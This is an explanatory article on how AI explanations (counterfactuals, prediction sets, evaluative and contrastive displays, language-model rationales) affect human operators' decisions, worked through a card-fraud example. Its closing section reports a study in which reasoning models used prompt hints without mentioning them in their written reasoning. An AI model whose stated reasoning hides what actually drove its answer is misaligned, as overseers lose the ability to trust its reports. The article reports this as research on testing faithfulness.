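The chart divides the 50-point difference between the baseline and the score among the inputs. The counterfactual shows what the model would recommend if one fact were different. An analyst who tries to work out the counterfactual from the chart can get it wrong. If the bank declined payments at 35 instead of 50, she might subtract the address's 20-point bar from the score of 60, get 40, and conclude that the address made no difference to the outcome. In fact, changing the address would lower the score to 30, and the model would recommend approval.

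The falls in the table can't replace the bars either. They add up to 70 points, but the payment is only 50 points above the baseline. The 20 points that depend on A and N together disappear when either one is removed, so the table counts them twice.

### Searching for the nearest change

With three yes/no facts, the software can try every version of the payment. With 23 inputs, many of them numbers, it has to search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the case nearest to the real one that gets a different output. Their example was a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The software looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

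λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing that output, and d is the distance between x and x′. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the distance. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the model's output is close enough to y′.

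This search is much like training a model, except that the software keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the case. Standard training software can therefore run the search on neural networks. It can't do so directly on the tree-based models common in fraud detection, because their scores change in jumps, leaving no slope to follow.

Wachter and colleagues suggested this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

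MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, or how far its values typically lie from their median. If the MAD is £40 for payment amounts and 400 days for account ages, lowering the amount by £80 counts as a change of 2, and making the account 200 days older counts as a change of 0.5. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

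The choice of distance can make the result useful or absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search moved one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the scaled distance above, it left the grades unchanged and changed the exam score, along with race for some students.

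When the operator only cares which side of a threshold the score falls on, the squared penalty can rank a change that leaves the recommendation the same above one that reverses it. Suppose the bank sets y′ at 49, just low enough for approval. A low amount gives a score of 55, which is 6 from the target, and matching addresses give 30, which is 19 away. Both change one fact, so the formula ranks the low amount higher, even though the model would still recommend declining.

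### Several alternatives at once

Mothilal and colleagues dealt with this in DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method that produces a set of k altered cases c₁ to cₖ. It minimises

(1/k) Σ penalty(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity

The penalty falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. If the payment scores are treated as probabilities, the penalty is 1.20 for the low amount, 0.15 for matching addresses and zero for an old account. The second term keeps the alternatives close to the real case, and the third favors alternatives that differ from one another.

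Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two alternatives). For yes/no facts, distance is the share of facts that differ. The alternative with matching addresses and the one with an old account differ in two of three facts, so their entry is 0.6 and the diversity is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Pairing "matching addresses" with "matching addresses and a low amount" gives 0.44, and showing the same alternative twice gives zero.

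Users can also limit an input's range or forbid changes to it. DiCE is good at finding changes that reverse the model's output, though they can be large. In *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), its suggestions succeeded at least 99% of the time on credit card data, but the total change was five to six times as large as with a method that moves in small steps. Some of its altered cases also lay away from the real data.

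What-if sliders let an operator change inputs, such as the address or the amount, and see how the score changes. She can immediately test a specific doubt, including one that involves several inputs, but she learns the effects of only the changes she thinks to try.

A simpler display shows the distance to the threshold, which is 10 points for this payment. She can see from this that the case is fairly close, but not how easily the recommendation could be wrong. Another payment might score 90 but fall to 20 if a single record were mistaken. A third might score 52 and stay above 50 whichever record the bank corrected. The recommendation for the payment that scored 90 is easier to overturn, even though its score is much further from the threshold.

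### Finding the fact to check

Suppose the customer moved house last month and the bank may still have his old billing address. If it does, the addresses really match and the score should be 30. The recommendation to decline depends on a doubtful address mismatch, so the analyst should check that first. The account's age affects the score slightly more, but the bank recorded the opening date itself, so she has little reason to question it.

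This is probably the best use of a counterfactual for an operator, because it directs her to evidence outside the model. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggested that counterfactuals could guide an audit of the data for relevant errors. If the analyst confirms that the addresses differ, the counterfactual gives her no grounds to override the model. If they match, she still has to decide whether the payment is genuine, since a thief can have goods sent to the customer's address and take them from the doorstep.

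Most research on counterfactuals is about explanations for the person affected by the decision rather than the operator. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help that person understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future. Advice about getting a different result is called algorithmic recourse. The bank could tell the customer to use his billing address for deliveries or to try again when his account is older. This advice doesn't help the analyst decide about the payment in front of her, and a fraudster would also find it useful.

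Recourse software should ignore inputs the customer can't change, such as his age, but software for the analyst should include them, because somebody may have typed his date of birth wrongly. Recourse software should also treat an alternative as near if the customer could reach it with little effort, whereas the analyst's software should treat it as near if a plausible error in the records would explain it.

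Even for recourse, the mathematically nearest change is often not the one people want. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactual matched the nearest one in only 63.81% of cases. A second study modeled how 41 people chose when facing realistic credit applications, and the model predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. Sometimes the person can't change anything. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, included a scene in which every relevant condition was fixed, and the counterfactual in that scene differed from an ordinary causal explanation only in its wording.

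*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) gives an example written for perfusionists, the operators who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The researchers showed them a recommendation from a hypothetical AI and described how the case would have to differ for the alternative action to be appropriate. A perfusionist can compare that description with the current patient's condition.

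### Where counterfactuals mislead

Several equally small changes may each be enough to change the recommendation. For example, it might change if the addresses matched or if the account were older. Each change alters one fact, so software that shows a single counterfactual has to pick between them, perhaps based on an arbitrary scaling of the inputs. If it shows only the account's age, the analyst won't learn that an outdated address could also have caused the recommendation.

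An input missing from a counterfactual may still matter. In the law-school example, all five students' final counterfactuals came from the same model, but those for the two Black students changed their race as well as their exam scores, while those for the three white students changed only the scores. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

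A search can also suggest impossible changes. If it alters each input separately, it may suggest that an applicant get a higher degree and become younger, as Mothilal and colleagues point out. They remove such suggestions with causal rules, which somebody has to supply. Images are harder, because changes too slight for a person to see can alter a classifier's answer. Such a change meets the definition of a counterfactual, but a radiologist would learn nothing from it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, names the difficulty of generating realistic counterfactuals as the method's main limitation.

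Retraining can make a counterfactual out of date. A search for the nearest change tends to stop just across the threshold, where a small shift in the model is enough to reverse the result. An applicant who raises his income to the £45,000 given in a counterfactual may find that the new model requires £47,000. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same. Retraining is less of a problem for an analyst deciding today's payment, but what she has learned from past counterfactuals may stop being true.

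One remedy is to give a range of values instead of a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) calls these interval counterfactuals. For example, the screen might show that any account age over 90 days would have led to approval. A value well inside the range is more likely than one at its edge to still lead to approval after the model is retrained.

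The most dangerous mistake is to confuse a change in the model's input with a change in the world, which people can also do with SHAP bars. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a woman learns that her diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. This doesn't show what a drug that altered her insulin would do, because the calculation holds her other measurements constant and a treatment might change them too.

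In principle, researchers could test a counterfactual by making the change in reality and checking whether the outcome follows. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes this as an advantage of the method but notes that it is rarely practical. Researchers cannot, for example, produce a patient whose anatomy matches an altered scan.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

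Much of the psychological case for counterfactuals comes from Ruth Byrne of Trinity College Dublin. She argues that someone who hears "He would have been under the limit if he had drunk less" thinks of both what happened and what might have happened, while someone who hears "He was over the limit because he drank a lot" at first thinks only of what happened. Eye-tracking experiments support this, since people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities. The extra possibility gives them more information but takes more mental effort.

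In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether counterfactuals, which show what would change a model's output, help people understand the model. They asked 127 online participants to predict whether an app would judge various drinkers to be over the legal limit for driving. After each of the first 40 predictions, participants saw the app's answer with a counterfactual, a causal explanation or a bare statement of the result. They got no feedback on the next 40. Across both phases, they predicted correctly 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with the bare statement. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the bare statement was statistically significant.

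Participants found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, and this difference was much clearer than the one in accuracy. They also did better on yes/no facts, such as whether the drinker had eaten, than on numbers, such as weight. This suggests that a counterfactual like "if the addresses had matched" may be easier to learn from than one that changes the amount, although participants did better on yes/no facts with all three displays.

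The app used a standard formula and the experiment treated its answers as correct, so anyone who correctly predicted the app's answer also got the right answer. An analyst at the bank who could predict every recommendation would still have to spot the wrong ones.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested predicting the AI's decisions separately from making one's own. In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 explained cases and then predicted the app's answers in 16 new ones. Some saw cases from the drink-driving app and others from an invented chemical safety app. Participants rated counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted no better with them.

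In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals made more correct decisions overall, but their advantage held only when driving or handling the chemical was safe. When it was unsafe, those who had seen causal explanations did better. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation helps most when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach". If that carries over to fraud, an analyst might learn more from a plain reason for declining a payment than from a counterfactual about approving it.

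Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, used apps that were wrong in every explained case. Counterfactual explanations had no advantage over causal ones in either experiment. People agreed with the drink-driving app's wrong answers in 42% to 43% of new cases, compared with 52% to 53% for the chemical app. Whichever explanation they had seen, people using the drink-driving app could use what they already knew about alcohol.

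Counterfactuals may also persuade people to change their minds. *Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which an AI recommended a different programme from the one a participant had chosen and explained that the outcome in past cases would have been worse under the participant's choice. Between a third and nearly half of participants switched. The corresponding causal explanation did not seem to have this effect.

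### Whether they improve decisions

In 2026, Röber and colleagues tested how well 236 people could estimate house prices. Each person saw an AI's price estimate with either no explanation, scores for the importance of each input, a single-point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The single-point group also tended to do better, but not significantly, and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for choosing intervals over no explanation than for choosing them over single points.

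The interval group may have improved simply by moving closer to the AI's figure while it was on the screen. Better understanding doesn't seem to be the reason, because no group did better than the others when participants later had to predict the AI's estimates without seeing them. In the last part of the experiment, the interval group also chose to let the AI make the estimate more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the facts about the house were visible. Following this AI usually gave better estimates, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

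People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy may affect how much they use its explanations. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of AI predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved performance, especially among participants told that the AI's accuracy was low. The researchers suspected that people who believed the AI was accurate accepted its predictions too readily and paid less attention to the explanations.

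*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) found that counterfactuals, input contributions and if-then rules all increased clinicians' trust in a risk model and their understanding of it. The study also measured how much the explanations influenced clinicians, but this influence doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

The largest test of what-if tools had disappointing results. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran three tasks with 1,296 online participants each. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another, and identified a person's profession from a short biography in the third. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the important inputs highlighted.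 Others could also move sliders to change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change.

The interactive tools did not make decisions more accurate than the static highlights did, and they did not reduce overreliance. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people who had the interactive tools were more likely to call the AI's help useful. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Cheng and others in which interactive displays improved people's understanding of a model. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn how a model behaves without making better decisions.

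Part of the reason may be that participants had no specific question to answer with the tool. In a pilot with 15 people, some barely touched the controls and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." They had only the facts on the screen and couldn't check whether any were wrong, whereas a fraud analyst who suspects an address is out of date knows which input to change.

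The sliders may even have drawn participants' attention to the wrong inputs. In the pretrial task, participants who had used the sliders were more likely to name age and type of offence among the main influences on their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which predicted the outcome better than either. In the reoffending task, slider users named race and sex more often.

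## Showing alternative interpretations and uncertainty

While a counterfactual shows what the model would recommend if a fact about the payment were different, other displays show alternative explanations for the actual facts. Suppose the bank has a second model that estimates the probability of each possible explanation for a held payment. For the payment that scored 60, it gives 0.55 to account takeover, in which a thief has got into the customer's account, 0.30 to a genuine gift, and 0.15 to a false dispute, in which the customer makes the purchase and later denies it to get his money back.

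The simplest way to show alternative interpretations is a ranked list. An analyst who sees all three answers knows which records to open: recent password changes for a takeover, earlier orders to the same address for a gift, and past refund claims for a false dispute. A recommendation to decline, shown alone, wouldn't suggest any of these checks. But the list would look the same if the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so it doesn't show her whether the second answer is likely enough to check.

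### Calibrated probabilities

Adding the probabilities solves that problem if they are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the model predicts. Takeover and false dispute are both fraud, so the model gives this payment a 70% chance of fraud. If the model is calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 payments with that figure are fraudulent. If only 500 are, the model is overconfident, and the bank can use past outcomes to correct the figure on the screen to 50%.

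*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural network outputs often need correcting before they can be read as probabilities. The outputs add up to 1 across the possible answers, as probabilities do, but they don't necessarily match how often each answer is correct.

A calibrated probability lets an analyst weigh the costs of the two errors. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs £300 and declining a genuine one costs £100. At a 70% chance of fraud, approving costs £210 on average and declining costs £30. Declining is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 25%.

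Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell cases apart. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that gave every payment a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the fraudulent ones.

A calibrated figure can also be wrong for an analyst who has relevant information that the model didn't use. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 payments at 70%, the customer had told the bank about a present, and only five of those 100 were fraudulent. The model is still calibrated over all 1,000 payments, but an analyst who has read the customers' messages should use 5% for those 100 and 77% for the other 900. Hullman and colleagues conclude that people should simply trust calibrated probabilities only when they have no relevant information beyond what the model used.

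### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a short list of answers whose length varies from case to case. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the true answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even if the scores are not calibrated.

The bank needs some past payments that it did not use to train the model and whose true explanations it knows. Suppose it has 99. For each one, it takes the probability the model gave to the true answer and subtracts it from 1. The result is small if the model favoured the truth and large if it didn't. The bank sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

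k = (number of cases + 1) × coverage = 100 × 0.90 = 90

rounding up if the result isn't a whole number. If the 90th smallest value is 0.80, the set for a new payment includes every answer for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.80. In other words, it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

| Answer | Probability | 1 − probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
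| Genuine gift | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| False dispute | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |

The analyst sees "takeover or gift". If the model had given takeover a probability of 0.96, she would have seen only "takeover", so a longer list indicates that the model is more uncertain.

The method works because, if the new payment comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the value for its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The bank doesn't know that value yet, but at least 90% of the time it falls within the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the set contains the true answer.

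The 90% guarantee holds on average over cases and doesn't apply to this payment, for which the model's own probabilities for takeover and gift add up to only 85%. Suppose three-quarters of a bank's payments are straightforward. The bank could reach 90% overall with sets that contain the truth for 98% of those payments but only 66% of the difficult ones, where analysts would rely on the sets most. Some versions of the method can guarantee coverage for chosen groups of cases, but they need more data. The guarantee also lapses if fraudsters change their methods, because new payments then no longer resemble the old ones. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that wrongly described the sets as a personalised measure of uncertainty.

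### How people use a set

The set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. An analyst who treated takeover and gift as equally likely would be ignoring the model's estimate that takeover is nearly twice as likely. If she guarded against the worst outcome, she would decline every payment whose set contained takeover, including one with a 20% chance of takeover and an 80% chance of being a gift. Approving that payment would cost £60 on average, compared with £80 for declining it.

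In earlier studies that Hullman and colleagues review, some people chose their own answer and then checked whether it was in the prediction set, while others considered only the answers in the set. Clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, gives a sensible rule for a set that contains both "will respond" and "will not respond": the doctor should monitor the patient more closely or order more tests, but shouldn't change the treatment because of it. The fraud analyst's equivalent is to phone the customer.

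Long prediction sets can waste people's effort. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets produced by three conformal methods with the labels that several experts had given each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

### Experiments with sets and probabilities

In the largest recent experiment, people had to choose from a shortlist made by an AI. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. At each step, the AI narrowed the available moves and the player picked from those that remained. These players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the 30% probably came from the AI's skill, since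 it was much better than unaided players, but the improvement over the AI alone shows that the players added something. This design would be riskier for a bank, because an analyst limited to the shortlist couldn't correct the model when the true answer was missing.

There is less evidence on displays that show the full probabilities. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared such a display with four other conditions, using puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. With 20 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

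Two experiments from 2024 tested prediction sets that people were free to ignore. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

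People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium effect. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets made people significantly faster on only one task, classifying names.

The sets helped most when they contained a single answer and so looked just like an ordinary recommendation. The experiment had no group that always saw only the model's top answer, so it doesn't show that showing sets is better than showing that answer alone. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, much more often than the people who had its help, and it was also more accurate than they were at classifying names.

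*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared prediction sets with the model's top answer alone and with a fixed-length list. On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate than those who saw the other displays, and sometimes less. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. That is encouraging for unfamiliar types of fraud, although the coverage guarantee doesn't hold for such cases.

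### Evaluative AI

Probabilities and sets show which answers are plausible but give no reasons for any of them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI, a display that gives reasons for and against every plausible answer and usually omits the recommendation. The software may first filter out unlikely answers. The operator then picks an answer to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and can switch to another at any time.

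In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the software narrows them to three. When the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software lists the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes similar working software that takes its evidence from images of the skin.

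Miller bases his case on how good decision-makers think. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. An ordinary explanation gives only the case for the AI's answer, so it doesn't help decision-makers look for evidence against their own hypotheses. When Miller described the two approaches at a talk as two friends giving advice, all but three of more than 100 people preferred the friend who comments on their ideas to the one who tells them what to do.

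One way to calculate the evidence is a quantity known as the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

Suppose 30% of genuine gifts among held payments include gift wrapping, compared with 3% of other held payments. Wrapping is ten times as common among gifts, so its weight is log 10, or +2.3. If a new device appears in 10% of gifts and 50% of other held payments, its weight is log 0.2, or −1.6. Together the two facts double the odds that the payment is a gift, if they are independent. If one in five held payments is a gift, the probability rises from 20% to 33%. An analyst who saw only a long green bar for the wrapping and a shorter red one for the device might overlook the 20% starting probability and conclude that the payment is probably a gift.

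The obvious objections to evaluative AI are that it takes more effort and time. Miller accepts that it won't reduce mental load and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, and says recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. These include the decisions of a fraud analyst with hundreds of payments to clear, though she might use evaluative AI for the few largest.

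A more serious objection is that hiding a recommendation discards useful information when the AI is more accurate than the person. Hullman and colleagues note that statistical models have generally outperformed human judgement when people had no information the model lacked. For example, the people who judged used-car prices would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

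### Tests of evaluative AI

The newest direct test found no difference in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI's help was right 70% of the time. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. This group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only the recommendation.

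Benk and Miller's main interest was in how much evidence people required before they said that a theme was present. They measured this separately from how well people could tell the cases apart, using two standard formulas:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false ones they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity here means how well a person tells real from false, not how much the model's output changes when an input changes. Suppose one analyst declines 80% of fraudulent payments and 20% of genuine ones, while a second declines 90% of fraudulent payments and 34% of genuine ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, but their thresholds are 0 and −0.43. The second analyst needs less evidence to call a payment fraudulent, so she catches more fraud but also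 declines more genuine payments.

All three designs with a recommendation lowered people's thresholds, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.21 with the exploration tool and 0.34 with the explanation and uncertainty signs. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 lower than the group working alone, but the difference was not significant. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but their thresholds were no different.

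Benk and Miller call the lower thresholds a hidden bias. That may be too harsh, because people without AI were reluctant to accept themes, and the recommendations moved them towards a neutral threshold. The gap between evaluative AI and the bare recommendation was also only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each group's estimate. Still, the experiment shows that two displays can produce the same accuracy with a different mix of errors.

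Kornowicz (2024) found less encouraging results in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In October 2024, 375 people in Germany used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the individual earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

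| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person are a noisy measure. The group also took longer than people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation, and this difference was statistically significant. Of the 91 people who had to click to see the evidence, 57 opened it in every round.

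The design may not have tested the idea fairly. The task had only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, and the display was therefore a SHAP chart sorted into two columns. Miller had in mind problems with several possible answers, such as diagnosis.

The best result for evaluative AI came from an earlier experiment that offered three answers. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it supported, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without the AI's answer. The third group had a Brier score of 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the first (lower is better), and took no longer. They agreed with the AI's wrong answers 53.3% of the time, compared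 with 73.9% for the first group, but they also disagreed with its right answers more often (24.4% compared with 17.8%). The second group disagreed with right answers 41.3% of the time.

The researchers had picked the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. If the same rates applied to a yes/no decision, hiding the recommendation would gain 20.6 correct decisions for every 100 wrong recommendations and lose 6.6 for every 100 right ones, so it would help overall only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time. At the bank, where the model is right about 85% of the payments that reach the analysts, hiding the recommendation would gain about three correct decisions per 100 payments and lose between five and six. With three possible answers, the threshold would be lower, because people who avoid the AI's wrong answer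 can choose another wrong one. Analysts might treat a more accurate model differently.

The evidence also misled people. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, but the true answer was high. The evidence came from the same model as the hidden recommendation, so when the model was wrong, the evidence usually was too. Source documents can be a more independent check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 participants rated the underlying documents the most useful information, whether the documents came with a bare certainty score or a written explanation.

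### Contrasting the AI's answer with the likely human one

A contrastive explanation compares the recommendation with one alternative and gives the reasons for preferring the recommendation in the case as it stands, whereas a counterfactual describes a different case. The comparison is most useful if the alternative is the answer the operator had in mind. For the card payment, the screen might show: "Many analysts would take this for a gift. The model rates account takeover as more likely because the password changed an hour earlier."

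In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model makes a recommendation and another, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts the answer a person would probably give. The software finds where the two answers differ, and a language model turns the differences into prose.

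The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates for her. The ordinary explanation covers the intensity of pilates, its benefits and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation includes only two points, that many people would choose resistance training and that pilates does more for flexibility.

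The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person made five choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The last five measured skill, adjusted for the first five. The simulated AI was right in ten of the 14 assisted choices.

| Help during the 14 choices | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
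| Contrast with a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. Those who saw ordinary explanations did not do significantly better than people with no AI. The prediction may have mattered less than the act of comparing, since the predicted contrast's advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). People who scored high on a test of open-mindedness gained the most from the predicted contrast. Learning was measured within a single session, so it may not last.

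The contrast did not improve the assisted decisions. Accuracy during the 14 choices was 56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with the ordinary explanation, not a significant difference. Overreliance was 58% in both groups. Even people who had first committed to their own answer followed the AI's wrong recommendations 59% of the time, although this interface step had reduced overreliance in some earlier experiments. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive.

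The choice of alternatives may also explain why the contrast didn't help people catch errors. Whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the predicted alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, so participants were comparing two wrong answers while the right one was among the other five.

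## Written explanations from language models

In the exercise experiment, the language model only put into words a comparison that other software had made. In many newer systems, a language model writes the whole explanation and often makes the recommendation too. For the card payment that scored 60, it might write: "This looks like fraud. The account is three days old, the order is large, and the delivery address doesn't match the billing address."

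An analyst can read this explanation without knowing what a SHAP value is. But the text presents the order's size as prominently as the other two facts, even though size added only 5 of the 50 points. A language model can also give reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

### Why the stated reasons need not be the real ones

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software picks one. The text so far includes the instructions, the details of the case and whatever the model has already written, so the order matters. If the recommendation comes first,

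P(answer, reasons | case) = P(answer | case) × P(reasons | case, answer)

where the vertical line means "given". The reasons can't have influenced an answer that was already there. If the software had happened to pick "approve" instead of "decline", the model would probably have gone on to write reasons for approving.

Many developers therefore have the model write its reasoning before its answer, a format called chain of thought:

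P(reasons, answer | case) = P(reasons | case) × P(answer | case, reasons)

The reasoning can now affect the answer, and often improves it on hard problems. But the answer also depends directly on the case file, so a fact in the file can change the recommendation without appearing in the written reasoning.

Sometimes a language model explains a recommendation it had no part in making. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a skin-disease experiment in which an image classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, wrote reasons to support it. GPT-4V could not describe how the classifier had reached the diagnosis.

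Developers can tie the text more closely to the model by calculating an explanation first and having a language model write it up. Warren and colleagues did this for some participants in their fact-checking experiment. Their software found the passages in the source documents that affected the AI's certainty, and the language model then described the effect of each. One explanation was for the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. It listed the match between "expended to" in a document and "invested in building" in the claim as an influence on the AI's certainty. This may describe the model accurately, but it doesn't help anyone judge the claim.

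Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and from utility (whether it helps them do what they set out to do). The windmill explanation may have been faithful without being useful. Fluent text is often plausible whether or not it is faithful or useful.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

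Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the model's stated reasons reflect the change. A bank could give the model two copies of a payment file, one with an added note that a senior analyst suspects fraud. If the model approves the payment without the note but declines it with the note, then the note changed the recommendation, and an explanation that mentions only the delivery address is unfaithful.

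In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model can use a hint like this without working anything out in writing, so its written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that need many steps.

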